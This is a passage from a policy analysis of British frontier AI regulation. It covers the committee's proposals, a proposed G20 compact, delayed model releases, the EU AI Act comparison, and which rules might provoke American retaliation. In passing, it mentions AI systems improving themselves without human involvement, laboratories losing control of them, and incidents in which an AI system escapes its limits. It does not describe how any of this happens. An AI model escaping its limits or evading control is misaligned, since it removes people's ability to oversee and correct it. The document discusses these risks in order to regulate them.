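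Yet the committee also observed that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Taken literally, that would make much of the committee's own programme pointless. It is too pessimistic about products sold in Britain, because Parliament can set conditions for doing business there and penalise companies that break them. The remark is more accurate about what happens before a sale, since British inspectors cannot enter a laboratory in San Francisco to see how it contains a model during training, and an American court might not help them. The rules in the fourth row of the table would therefore depend most on other governments.

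### International agreement first

Twelve days after the committee published its report, Burnham set out a different order of priorities. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for it. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth, that the public should be confident AI is a force for good, is more of an aim than a rule.

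Burnham argued that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that nations had to act together to keep control. He also said elected governments should shape its future. His implied case for going to the G20 first is strong. A British law would not prevent a laboratory abroad from losing control of such a system, but an agreement that included the United States and China might.

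The announcement committed the government to passing the cyber bill but did not mention a frontier AI bill. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, so the domestic arrangement would stay voluntary. He did not say that a domestic law had to wait for the compact but, unlike the frontier AI bill, the compact had a date and a cabinet committee.

An agreement would also reduce the risk of retaliation, since Washington could hardly punish Britain for applying rules that both countries had accepted. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot make binding law. If ministers wait for it, any large member can delay British regulation by refusing to agree, and the United States could do so without threatening retaliation. The MPs avoided this problem by recommending domestic measures now and a convention in 2027. Britain could start with incident reporting,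 which is both one of Burnham's guardrails and part of the cyber bill, and offer it to the G20 as a working example.

Any compact would also need a way to check that members were keeping to it. Narayan said in October that the government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help verify developers' claims. If British engineers found a reliable way to do that, other governments would have a reason to include Britain.

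### Do companies hold models back from Britain?

Smith's main argument against the October amendment is that Britain depends on quick access to foreign models and that regulation is already slowing that access. Smith's evidence is a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. According to Smith, it found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States.

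A frontier AI law cannot have caused the British figure, because Britain did not have one. Rules on data protection, copyright or online content could be responsible, as could business decisions that have little to do with law, such as launching first in the largest market. Smith blames "regulatory friction", but the percentage of late releases does not show why any of them was late.

Britain may also be getting some AI products late because of EU rules. Companies often treat Europe as one region when they plan a launch. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 but did not release it in Britain or the EU until February 2025. If developers keep doing this, EU rules will delay some launches in Britain whether or not Britain passes any rules of its own.

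Of every 100 releases, then, about 93 reached Britain on time and 89 reached the EU on time. If the whole difference came from the EU's stricter technology laws, including its AI Act, then moving from British rules to European ones would mean four fewer releases in every hundred arrived on time. That would annoy British businesses, especially if one of the four was the best model of the year, but it would be far less serious than losing access. In these figures, a short delay also counts the same as a model that never arrives, although the two are very different for a hospital or a bank.

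### The European comparison

The EU gets most of its accelerators, cloud services and frontier models from the same American companies as Britain, and it has regulated frontier developers anyway. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American diffusion rule. Developers of such models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

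The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are close to what the British committee wants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

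Dependence alone, therefore, does not stop a government from regulating frontier developers. One objection is that the EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million, so a developer has far more to lose by leaving the EU. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer makes £1 of profit per inhabitant a year in each market, and that obeying a new safety law in either market costs £100 million a year. It would stay in the EU, where it would still make £350 million, and leave Britain, where it would lose £31 million.

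If Britain's law resembles the EU's, the developer will already have paid for the tests and paperwork, and adapting them for Britain might cost only another £5 million. Staying would then bring in £64 million a year. A smaller market can therefore regulate at less cost to developers by following a larger one, as Britain already does to some extent with cloud switching. But Britain would have less freedom to design its own rules, and an unusual requirement, such as giving AISI a version of every model without safeguards, would still cost developers extra.

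Size gives less protection against the American government, which cares about more than companies' sales. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. The threat could apply to Britain as well as the EU, but it concerned taxes, online content and competition, not the safety of AI models. British companies could still buy accelerators without a licence in summer 2026.

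In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. European companies had also asked for a delay, and American officials were pressing Brussels hard. That same month Lutnick tied lower tariffs on steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. These causes are hard to separate, but the proposal left the main duties on general-purpose models in place. If American pressure produced the delay, it did much less for frontier developers than for companies that use AI.

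The June order on Anthropic's models was also no harsher on the EU, which has binding rules, than on Britain. But it covered the whole world, so it is only a weak test of whether binding rules lead to worse treatment.

### Other reasons for British caution

Growth policy explains much of the government's reluctance before the summer of 2026. Ministers wanted companies to invest in Britain and British organisations to use more AI. The committee cites estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. That would raise annual output by about £12 billion each year at the bottom of the range and by up to £38 billion at the top. A minister who believed either estimate might hesitate over any rule that could slow adoption, even if every AI company were British.

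The committee thinks this reasoning is backwards, because people will not use AI widely unless they trust it. That is plausible for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but less obvious for the millions of people who already use chatbots without asking who tested them.

Copyright also delayed AI legislation. In June 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was planning a comprehensive AI bill that would cover copyright as well as safety, which pushed legislation back to a later session of Parliament. The Lords had just spent months fighting the government over copyright in a bill about data, and ministers had good reason to fear that peers would use any general AI bill to continue that fight. Under Kyle's plan, safety rules would have to wait until the two sides had settled the copyright dispute.

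Parliamentary time was short too. The cyber bill was fairly uncontroversial, yet it had not passed 383 days after its introduction. A frontier AI bill would have more opponents and probably take at least as long. Burnham's arrival in July 2026 and the break-up of the technology department also meant new ministers and officials had to take over the subject.

Ministers may also have been unsure what to regulate. Narayan told MPs that, according to AISI's tests, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would have grown almost sixfold while Parliament considered the cyber bill. A threshold that seemed high when MPs first read it could have covered nearly every new model by the time it took effect.

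Peers' proposals ran into the same difficulty. MLex describes one on the August list that would require proof that regulated AI services could neither carry out nor support cyberattacks. OpenAI could not have proved that about either of its Astra models after AISI's Zero Energy tests, so the proposal would have amounted to a ban, which its supporters may not have intended.

The October amendment fits these explanations fairly well. Ministers saved parliamentary time and avoided the subject of copyright by using an existing bill, and they avoided fixing a technical threshold too early by leaving the details to secondary legislation. They also acted soon after a series of alarming incidents, as you would expect if the government had put growth first until the risks became harder to ignore. Fear of Washington would have been a reason not to table the amendment.

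That fear may still have affected what ministers left out of the amendment. No published account of it describes a licence for frontier models or a general power to stop them, the rules an American administration would dislike most. But these rules are also the hardest to write and the most expensive for developers, so a government thinking only of growth would have left them out too. The best direct evidence for fear of Washington is still the disputed press reports of early 2025 that ministers had delayed the frontier AI bill to please the Trump administration. Those reports concern a different prime minister and were nearly two years old by December 2026.

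### Which rules would be hardest to defend

A licensing system would be among the rules most likely to provoke retaliation. Every frontier developer would need British permission before launching a model, so all of them would have reason to complain to Washington at once. Each late decision would look like a trade barrier, even if the regulator was only short of staff. The risk would be greater if the licence covered training in the United States, because American officials would see Britain as claiming authority over work on American soil.

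A power to stop a model is different, because Parliament could pass it and ministers might never use it. The risk of retaliation would come mostly when a minister ordered an American company to withdraw a product. Withdrawing that product from Britain would only comply with the order, so to retaliate the company would have to withdraw something else or persuade the American government to act on tariffs or chips. A stop order supported by strong evidence of danger would be easier to defend than one that looked like punishment, and Britain could point to Washington's own treatment of Fable 5.

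Compulsory testing before release falls in between. The tests are a small burden on developers, and the US government now wants them too. But the White House showed in September that it cares who sees a new model first. A British law that let American testers start earlier would be less likely to cause a dispute, though it might leave AISI too little time for its own work.

Incident reporting is a much safer requirement for Britain to impose. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies now decide for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI system escapes its limits, and that governments are demanding change. The American government is one of them, since Trump's task force told developers in October to report security incidents. A British requirement would add some paperwork to a duty developers already have. According to Telecompaper, the British government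 wants to share information abroad under the cyber bill only with European partners and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States. American officials might therefore learn from British reports, which would give them a reason to support the requirement.

Duties on British users are safer still, provided they do not become a ban on American products. Parliament can require a bank to test an AI agent before giving it access to customers' accounts, or require a hospital to keep a fallback, without ordering any American company to do anything. Suppliers might even benefit by selling the testing tools.

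The rules least likely to annoy Washington would also do the least about the dangers Burnham described. Incident reports are filed after something has gone wrong, and a British hospital that uses AI carefully has no influence over a model that a foreign laboratory is still training. If ministers chose rules on that basis alone, they could pass a sensible law on the use of AI in Britain and still have no control over the companies that build it.
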